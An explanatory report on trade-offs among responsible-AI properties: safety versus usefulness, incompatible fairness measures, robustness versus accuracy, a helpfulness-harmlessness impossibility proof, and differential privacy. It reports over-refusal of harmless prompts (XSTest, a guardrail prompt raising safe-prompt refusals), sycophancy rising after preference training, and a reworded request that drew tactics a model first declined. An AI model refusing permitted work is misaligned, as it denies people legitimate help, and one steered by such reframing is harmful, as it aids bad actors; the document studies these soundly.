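# Trade-offs between responsible-AI dimensions: how improving safety, privacy or fairness can worsen another property

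## The properties in conflict and what counts as a trade-off

Besides capability, developers, users and regulators want an AI system to be safe, fair and truthful, to protect personal data, and to keep working when conditions change. Each of these properties is a responsible-AI dimension, and improving one can worsen another. For instance, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may find that it also refuses ordinary ones.

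*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that training techniques aimed at one dimension "consistently degraded others". Stanford HAI adds that no shared framework measures or compares these trade-offs, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is getting better at managing them.

The finding is best read as a claim to test. Its three supporting studies are *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), an evaluation of language models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), and *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* by Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025). Stanford HAI concedes that they cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose AI. The chapter's highlight uses the word "consistently", but the body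 has milder wording: improvement on one dimension "tends to" come at the expense of another. "Consistently" looks too strong even for these three studies, because Kemmerzell and Schreiner found one family of techniques with only minor trade-offs, and Cecchini and colleagues compared finished models without applying any technique to them.

Writers on AI ethics had acknowledged tensions between principles some years earlier. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) listed ten interactions among six properties that recur in ethics guidelines, not all of which are conflicts. For example, training a model to withstand attacks tends to raise its accuracy when training data are scarce and lower it when they are plentiful. They also warned that developers may resolve a conflict haphazardly by letting one principle override the other entirely.

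### The dimensions and their scores

For a language model, safety mostly means not producing harmful or unlawful content. One test, AILuminate, uses prompts from 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, and grades a system on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Usefulness is the extent to which a system does what people legitimately ask of it. One simple measure is the percentage of harmless requests it answers.

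Privacy, in the technical literature, means that a model does not leak its training data. Wasif and colleagues score it by staging a membership inference attack, in which an adversary tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. A higher success rate means worse privacy. Robustness is the ability to perform as expected under varied or hostile conditions, and researchers can score it as accuracy on inputs altered to cause errors. Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of why a system produced an output. One common approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and measure how often the two agree.

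Truthfulness covers getting facts right and admitting uncertainty. AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

Fairness is hard to treat as a single property because people mean incompatible things by it. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, which in their account favours the model with the fewest errors overall, from group fairness, which favours similar error rates across groups. For example, suppose one model errs on 5% of one group and 15% of another group of equal size, or 10% of people overall, while a second model errs on 12% of each group. The first model has better individual fairness but worse group fairness than the second. A researcher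 who switches from one model to the other can therefore report either a gain or a loss in fairness, depending on which measure they use.

The same caution applies to every dimension, since a score is only a stand-in for the property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were supposed to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested, including the definition of "harmlessness". Yet researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

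Two measures that stand in for truthfulness can give very different results. A leaderboard run by the company Vectara measures how often models insert false information when they summarise a document, and its 15 best models have hallucination rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. On AA-Omniscience, which tests models on knowledge questions in fields such as law and medicine, Stanford HAI gives rates between 22% and 94% for 26 models. Both measures are called "hallucination rate", but an intervention (a deliberate change to a model or its settings, meant to improve one dimension) could easily change one without changing the other.

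A scoring rule can create a conflict between properties. AA-Omniscience does not penalize refusals, so a model that declined every question would be useless but would score 0, higher than any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

The dimensions also overlap. For *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), one author and two language models sorted 144 workshop papers by dimension. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was about 0.88 for privacy but only about 0.5 for machine ethics and safety. A paper on how safety fails under attack, for instance, is equally about robustness. A reported trade-off between safety and robustness therefore needs checking to see how the researchers separated the two.

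### How developers train a language model

Much of the evidence on language models comes from interventions at some stage of training. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text to predict how the text continues. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

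The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model further on them until it produces similar ones. If the examples include polite refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse.

Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that a scoring model rates highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their rankings. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. It makes the preferred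 answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer.

All these stages adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so training for one behaviour can change others. *Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, for example, that RLHF has lowered models' scores on some standard tests. Developers reduced the losses by mixing some pre-training back in, and human raters liked the answers no less.

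Safety training involves a trade-off between two kinds of error: harmful compliance, which is giving unsafe content in answer to a harmful request, and over-refusal, which is declining a harmless one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the test suite *XSTest* to expose over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, such as how to kill a person. Their best-known example is the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?", which Meta's Llama 2 treated as a request for illegal drugs.

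An evaluation needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly harmless but useless, while a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless prompts. Researchers now commonly report the two results together. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, reports compliance rates on two sets of harmful prompts, where lower is better, and two sets of harmless ones, where higher is better.

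### Association, side effect and limit

People who say that safety and usefulness "trade off" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An association across models is a pattern in which models that score higher on one dimension tend to score lower on another. Establishing it requires scores for many models on both dimensions. In *aiXamine* (2026), for example, the correlation between safety and utility is −0.39, a moderate tendency with many exceptions. A correlation like this does not show that safety work made any model less useful, because models also differ in size, age, training data and their makers' priorities, any of which could produce the pattern.

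Two properties can even be positively correlated across models when improving one worsens the other. Suppose safety training lowers the usefulness of every developer's models by three points, but the richest developers make both the safest and the most useful models. Safety and usefulness would then rise together across models, although the training made every model less useful.

A side effect is the change that an intervention causes in a dimension it was not aimed at. To show one, a study should compare the same model with and without the intervention and hold everything else fixed. Röttger and colleagues gave 250 safe prompts to a small open model from the French company Mistral, first without and then with a guardrail prompt, a standing instruction to behave safely, in front of each one. With the guardrail prompt, unsafe answers became rarer, but full or partial refusals of safe prompts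 rose from 4 to 47. Only the instruction had changed, and they had switched off the random element in the model's answers, so little else could explain these changes.

Side effects are harder to identify after retraining, because two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different models. A researcher therefore needs several runs, or at least an estimate of the uncertainty, before calling a small drop a side effect. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

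A side effect found in one model may not appear in another. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), safety methods that change the prompt sometimes made older models such as LLaMA2-7B less truthful and more biased, but newer and larger models seemed less affected. This weakens the case for the AI Index's claim, because its evidence on language models comes from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, well behind the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) of late 2026.

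A limit is a point past which no available method can improve one dimension without worsening another. This is by far the strongest of the claims, and failed attempts cannot prove it, because a new method may succeed. A wide search that finds nothing better makes a limit more plausible for now. A proof can establish one permanently, but only where its assumptions hold.

Many side effects are not limits. In the same tests by Röttger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused only 21 of the 250 safe ones. So the 47 refusals by the Mistral model with its guardrail resulted from one particular instruction in one small model, and safety on this test did not require them.

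Training data can matter in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what a user says, across the training stages of the open model OLMo 3. The rate more than doubled after the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, but training on one part of the preference data alone gave a lower rate than training on another. A different choice of data would have avoided some of the damage, so the doubling alone does not show that preference training in general makes models sycophantic.

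The AI Index highlight mixes all these claims. Its headline, that the dimensions are "at odds with one another", sounds like a claim about a limit, but the sentence below it describes side effects of training techniques. Cecchini and colleagues compared released models, which can only show an association.

### Four models compared

An invented example illustrates the difference between a real trade-off and an avoidable loss. In this example, safety is the percentage of harmful requests that a model declines, and usefulness is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers.

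| Model | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 85 |
| C | 80 | 84 |
| D | 70 | 95 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every dimension measured and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is ten points safer and one point more useful. Anyone who uses C and cares only about these two scores loses nothing by switching to B.

Switching between A, B and D always improves one property and worsens the other. These three models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. Going from A to B gains 25 points of usefulness and loses 5 of safety, which is five points of usefulness gained for each point of safety lost. Going from B to D gains another 10 points of usefulness but loses 20 of safety, which is only half a point gained for each point lost. A children's helpline and a chemistry laboratory could reasonably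 choose different models from these three, but neither has a reason to choose C.

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.84, far stronger than the one in *aiXamine*. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that more safety always means less usefulness, and would miss the improvement from C to B, which worsens neither property.

Dominance depends on what the tests cover and how precise they are. If C protected personal data better than B, adding a privacy score to the table would put C back on the frontier. With 1,000 harmless prompts per model, chance alone would often produce a one-point gap in usefulness, so a careful evaluator would say that B is safer than C and about equally useful.

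The frontier depends on which models are available, so a new model can move it. Suppose a developer releases a fifth model, E, that scores 95 for safety and 88 for usefulness. E dominates A, B and C, so the frontier shrinks to E and D. The step from A to B forced a choice between safety and usefulness only while the original four models were the only ones available.

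## Proofs that some properties cannot be had together

Researchers have proved that some definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once, that robustness can conflict with accuracy, and that it can be impossible to help honest users without also helping malicious ones. Each result depends on the assumptions used to prove it.

### Fairness against fairness

The fairness proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The data also supported the reply from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it reoffended.

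Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could happen with one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

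The equation follows from simple counting, as an example shows. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. A tool with an FNR of 0.2 rates 400 of them high-risk. If its PPV is 0.8, those 400 make up 80% of its high-risk ratings, so it gives 500 such ratings and 100 are wrong. Those 100 are all among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 20%.

A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2, with the same PPV and FNR. The tool rates 160 of the 200 reoffenders high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, or 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. As long as the PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, improving the software could not remove this gap unless its predictions became perfect.

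In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had equal positive predictive values for the two groups, its false positive rate, false negative rate or both had to differ between them.

Chouldechova described three ways of tuning such a tool, each of which equalises two of the measures and gives up the third. Applied to the invented groups, they come out as follows, with the group whose base rate is 0.5 always first:

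| Measures made equal | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% | 5% and 5% |
| FNR and FPR | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |

Equalising the PPV and the false-positive rate looks unattractive here, because the tool then misses 80% of the reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova found a similar problem with COMPAS, where the false-negative rate for black defendants would have had to rise to about 70%. She thought that equal error rates with unequal PPVs might be the best choice in at least some cases. A developer can equalise the error rates by setting a different high-risk threshold for each group, but the rating then means something different for each group. In the last row, "high-risk" means an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and a 50% chance in the other, so a judge who knew this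 would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

Many tools give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no rating. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions for such tools in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

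Their proof uses the fact that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Suppose non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and reoffenders have the same average score, y. If 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, then 50x + 50y = 50, or x + y = 1. If 20 of the 100 people in the other group reoffend, then 80x + 20y = 20, or 4x + y = 1. Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy both equations, which means that the tool predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions, such as giving everybody the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions, whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

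Allowing small differences between groups, instead of requiring exact equality, can make these measures compatible. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. A tool could have a PPV of 80%, an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 20% in the first group, and a PPV of 76%, an FNR of 20% and an FPR of about 17% in the second. No gap exceeds four points, which many people would accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the possible combinations of scores on a grid of values, and found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were still possible if the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

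This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. A tolerance of five points is large enough to allow some cases with unequal base rates and imperfect predictions.

How much room there is to meet all three conditions approximately depends on the data. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections of people that did so without lowering the PPV. They found such selections for most of the tasks they list, but not for one comparing rural and urban pupils in Ukraine, whose base rates were 27% and 9%. Their search used the true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict, so it shows that fair selections existed but not that a model could be trained to find them.

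All of this conflict lies inside a single dimension. Anyone who reports one number for "fairness" has already decided which measure to leave out.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that fairness is even harder to achieve in general-purpose language models. The theorems concern a tool that makes one kind of prediction about known groups. They apply directly when an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, but the same model also edits emails and answers questions about history, and each use calls for a different standard of fairness towards different people. Anthis and colleagues argue that a model cannot satisfy even one rigorous measure of fairness across all these uses. Developers cannot solve the problem by hiding people's gender or origin from the model, because language models readily infer such things from how people write. Despite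 its title, the paper gives an argument for impossibility, not a proof. It sensibly implies that fairness should be tested separately for each important use.

### Robustness against accuracy

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. Standard accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy when an adversary may alter each input slightly. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the most damaging small alterations during training and trains the model to classify the altered inputs correctly.

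In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a problem simple enough to analyse completely, to find out whether the loss of standard accuracy that often follows training for robustness is avoidable. Every input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is a number that equals the correct class with probability p, say 95%. Each weak clue is mostly random noise, with a slight lean towards the correct class.

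Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is right about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is right more than 99% of the time. To get the highest standard accuracy, a model should therefore rely on the weak clues. But an adversary who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move their average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes a model that relies on them wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong clue, because its two values, +1 and −1, are so far apart.

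Tsipras and colleagues proved that this problem affects every classifier. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1−δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1−p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. Lowering the standard accuracy to 96% raises the limit to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue can reach 95% on both measures.

This happens because the adversary can make one kind of case look exactly like another. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of cases, so even if all its errors fall within that 5%, it must go against the strong clue in at least four out of five of them. The adversary now shifts the weak clues in the other 95% of cases, where the strong clue is right, so that they look just like the cases where it is wrong. The classifier again goes against the strong clue at least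 four times out of five, and is now wrong when it does. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%. More training data would not help, because the input no longer contains the information needed to tell the cases apart.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images differ from the invented problem, where the two classes overlap because noise can produce the same input from either class. They measured the gap between classes in four standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the adversary in a typical experiment may change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel. The smallest gap was in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It was 0.094 after they removed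 three flawed examples, which is still about three times the change the adversary is allowed to make.

They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart and that the adversary can move an image by at most r. A classifier can give each image the label of the closest class. An altered picture of a cat is then at most r from the nearest possible cat and at least r from the nearest possible dog, so the label stays correct (ties aside). This classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy, so the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved does not apply to data with such a gap.

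The classifier requires a list of every possible image of a cat, which nobody has. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained still showed the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 94% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the most robust of their initial methods gave 84% and 49%. They attributed the trade-off to the training methods, and their results on the house numbers partly support this. When they added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, to adversarial training, standard accuracy rose from about 92% to 93% and robust accuracy from 54% to 58%, so at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable.

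A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn from examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems in which a perfectly accurate classifier is easy to learn, but learning a perfectly robust one takes an enormous amount of data, even though one exists. Each input contains one tiny number that reveals the correct label and several much larger numbers, each +1 or −1, that determine the label through an arbitrary lookup table. An adversary can erase the tiny number, so a robust classifier has to learn the table.

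With 16 large numbers, the table has 65,536 entries. A developer with 1,024 training examples sees fewer than 2% of them and must guess the rest, so robust accuracy is below 51% on average. Each additional large number doubles the size of the table. Real images are less arbitrary than the entries in this table, but more training data also reliably improved robustness when Prach and Lampert trained models on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

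In practice, robust image classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two kinds. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust models have standard accuracies between 50% and 84%, against about 94% for the ordinary reference model. The gap remains substantial when both models have the same architecture. On the evidence so far, it seems to come from a shortage of data and good training methods rather than a limit set by the images themselves.

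Both sides' theorems have limited relevance to chatbots, because they assume an adversary who makes small numerical changes to an input, while someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are only a small portion of the possible attacks.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* by rewriting a request. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. Then they wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asked what to expect. The model listed likely tactics, with examples, so anyone who wants to upset a coworker can get them by sending the second request.

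Perhaps a clever enough model could find an answer that helps only the honest user. To test this idea, Mattsson and colleagues set up a game between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player chooses a strategy, which may be a random mixture of moves, without seeing the other's choice. Both know the rules and the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI adviser has no such difficulty, but it cannot tell which player is asking, so its advice is in effect public. They proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

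- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice enables the defender to compute her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to compute his.
- **No situational awareness:** both players receive the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. The adviser can tell the defender alone, or publish everything, or say nothing.

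The proof works because anyone who knows one player's best strategy can work out most of the other's. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and a burglar tries one of them. The guard loses 3 if he tries the front door unguarded, 1 if he tries the back door unguarded, and nothing if he tries the door she is watching. Her best strategy is to watch the front door three quarters of the time, because her average loss is then 0.75 whichever door he tries. A burglar who knows this strategy can tell that both doors are worth trying. He only has to find the probability q of trying the front door that makes the guard's average loss the same whichever door she watches. Solving 1 − q = 3q gives q = 1/4.

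A game this small is easy to solve without advice. In a game with thousands of moves, the hard part is finding which moves belong in the mixture. Once the defender publishes its strategy, the attacker can see those moves and only needs to solve a set of linear equations. The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker can solve such equations, as well as any problem that the defender can solve. It excludes a rare class of games with certain kinds of ties. The result is interesting only if solving these games from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, because otherwise the attacker would not need advice. Computer scientists believe that it is harder but have not proved it.

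"Harmfulness" here means only what the attacker can compute, not how much the defender loses. The guard who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average however well informed the burglar is, and she might have done much worse without it. Publishing the advice could therefore be right even though it fails the second condition. The theorem also gives no measure of how much harm comes with a given amount of help.

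A second model, in which the players lack information rather than computing power, gives specific payoffs. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both search the same place, each gets a half, whether or not the treasure is there. Without advice, each player expects a half. If an adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker guesses correctly half the time, in which case each gets a half. Otherwise the defender gets 1, so her expected payoff is three quarters. If the advice is public, both search the right place and each gets a half, so the defender does no better than without advice.

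Sometimes the adviser can help the defender by publishing only part of what it knows. Another of their games has four equally likely situations, and a win is worth 1. In two situations only the defender's move matters, and she wins if she knows which situation it is. In the other two only the attacker's move matters, and he wins if he knows. Revealing everything gives each player a half on average, the same as revealing nothing. The defender does better if the adviser announces the situation when it is one of her two, and otherwise doesn't reveal which of the attacker's two it is. She then always wins in her two situations and wins half the time in the attacker's, which gives her three quarters on average, the same as she got from private advice in the treasure game.

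A partial answer is also possible in the coworker example. When Mattsson and colleagues asked the model for an answer that would help only a sincere person, its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which are of little use to a bully. Developers have started to train models to give partial answers like this to questions with both good and bad uses. The approach works only if there are facts that only the defender can use, and the treasure game has none. Even where a good partial disclosure exists, finding the best one can be computationally intractable.

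Outside games of pure conflict, a well-meaning adviser can leave the defender worse off. In one example, the defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and the adviser can prove publicly which she is. It does so when she is strong, because this deters the attacker. But when the adviser is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the adviser to −3.5 with it. The adviser could avoid this by committing in advance to stay silent.

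The more direct solution is to give up the third condition and find out who is asking. Companies already do this when they release their most capable models only to approved organisations at first. A model could also ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer than an impostor would. These checks help only if lying is difficult or expensive, since an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for a while to earn trust. Checking users' identities and histories also reduces their privacy somewhat, so resolving this conflict may create another.

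### Which assumption to break

Some proofs concern privacy, including one that exact fairness conflicts with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one record in the training data can change the result only slightly. Whether a proof matters in practice can depend on how strictly it defines its terms. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) showed that a classifier that keeps every training record confidential can have an accuracy of at most 1/2 + nε, where n is the number of records and ε is how much better than chance an attacker can tell which of two records the developer used. With 10,000 records and an ε of one in a million, the limit is 51%, which makes the classifier useless. With an ε of one in ten thousand, the formula gives 150%, so it no longer restricts accuracy.

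A developer can have both properties only if one of the proof's assumptions does not hold, and some assumptions are easier to change than others. The makers of COMPAS could not change how often people reoffend or predict it perfectly, so they had to accept some inequality and could only choose where it falls. Overlap between image classes is a property of the data, which a developer can at least measure. Developers have more control over chatbots, since they largely decide whether a chatbot gives everyone the same advice.

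The developer should also check that a proof's assumptions fit the problem. The theorem about public advice concerns information that an attacker can use against a defender. Explaining how to kill a Python process gives an attacker nothing useful, so the theorem does not justify a model's refusal to explain it.

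## Experiments that protect training data and measure the cost to fairness and truthfulness

Even when a proof establishes that two properties conflict, an experiment is needed to measure how much a developer loses in practice. For privacy, researchers can train the same model with and without a guarantee, usually differential privacy, and compare the results. Differential privacy generally reduces models' accuracy and knowledge, while its effects on fairness vary with the setting and the measure.

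### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. Differential privacy requires that the result would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. For every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

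Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the training procedure, which must include some randomness.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means stronger privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails, usually far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

Leaving δ aside, a budget of ε = 0.1 means that one record can make any result at most about 10% more likely. With a budget of 2, one record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, and with a budget of 8, about 3,000 times. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52% sure that the record was included if ε is 0.1, 88% sure if ε is 2, and 99.97% sure if ε is 8. A budget of 8 therefore guarantees very little, although real attackers usually learn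 much less than it allows.

The inequality also limits how well a model can learn a fact that appears in only one record. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would name her rare diagnosis correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If the record is included and ε is 2, the model can name it correctly at most about 7.4 times in 1,000. A better training method cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the definition. If three records contain the fact, the factor becomes e^6, or about 400, and the limit rises to about 400 times in 1,000. So a private model can still learn what many records have in common. For the same reason, a patient with several records in the data gets weaker protection than a patient with one.

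### Private training step by step

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. The procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. For each example, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's error on that example.
2. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to C, so that no example can have more than a certain influence.
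3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise, scaled to C, to hide the presence or absence of any one example.
4. Update the weights with the noisy average and go on to the next batch.

Every update uses up some of the privacy budget, so a developer who wants more updates within the same budget must add more noise to each.

Clipping reduces the influence of unusual examples most. A model soon does well on common patterns, so examples that contain them have short gradients, while examples the model still gets wrong tend to have long ones. If the clipping threshold C is 1, a common example with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, but a rare example with a gradient of length 5 loses four fifths of its influence.

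Noise then hides patterns that only a few examples share. Suppose each example in a group pushes a weight by 1 in the same direction, and the noise in the batch total has a standard deviation of 10. The noise hardly matters for a group of 900 examples, which pushes the weight by 900, but a group of 9 pushes it by only 9, which is less than the typical noise.

Small groups can therefore lose more accuracy than large ones. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, trace this finding to a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, which later papers on privacy and fairness regularly cite.

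Better methods can reduce the damage. The total noise grows with the number of weights, which is a serious problem for large models. Zheng and colleagues use a short private training run to find the few directions in which the weights mainly move, then add noise only along those directions. They report results close to ordinary fine-tuning. But the main directions probably reflect common patterns, so this method could raise average accuracy without doing much for rare facts or small groups.

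### Exact fairness under a privacy guarantee

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) proved that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even when the developer knows the full distribution of the data.

Suppose a lending tool wrongly rejects 5 of the 50 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, so the error rates are equal. If the first group gains one more creditworthy applicant, whom the tool accepts, that group's error rate falls from 10% to 9.8% and the tool is no longer exactly fair. When δ is zero, a private procedure that could produce this tool from the original dataset must also have some chance of producing it from the enlarged one. A private procedure that guarantees exact fairness on every dataset can therefore never produce this tool. The same reasoning rules out almost every tool except useless ones,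 such as one that accepts everybody.

The violation in this example is only 0.2 percentage points, which few people would mind. Cummings and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and, with high probability, approximately fair. Changing one record at a time can eventually turn any dataset into any other, so a private algorithm that was always approximately fair would again be useless. For most purposes a small chance of failure is acceptable, and the proof gives a developer no reason to expect a large loss of fairness. Any large loss in an experiment must have another cause, such as the noise or the way the developer trained the model.

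### Four properties of an image classifier

Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained models to classify faces by gender on four datasets. They used methods aimed at one property at a time and measured the effect on the others. Three of the methods had these effects:

| Method | Privacy | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Better | Worse | Worse | Mixed | Worse |
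| Local gradient alignment | Worse | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |
| Data augmentation | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Better | Better | Better |

Local gradient alignment trains a model so that the explanation of its output stays similar when the image changes slightly. Data augmentation adds more varied images to the training data, such as altered copies of the originals.

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations, according to Stanford HAI. A loss of that size could take a two-label classifier from 95% to 62%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This was the worst result, so it is a poor guide to the typical loss, but some of the private models may have been too inaccurate for anyone to use, whatever their other scores.

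Training aimed at fairness improved it only in the most biased models. In the rest, it reduced fairness, explainability and robustness. Developers have no reason to use the method on those models, so this is hardly a trade-off.

Data augmentation had the fewest side effects. It improved three properties and slightly worsened two, so a developer not already using it would probably want to start. No method improved all four of fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness, but the size of the losses depended heavily on the method.

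### Hospitals and banks that train a model together

Wasif and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each institution trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. These changes can still reveal something about the records, so the records need further protection.

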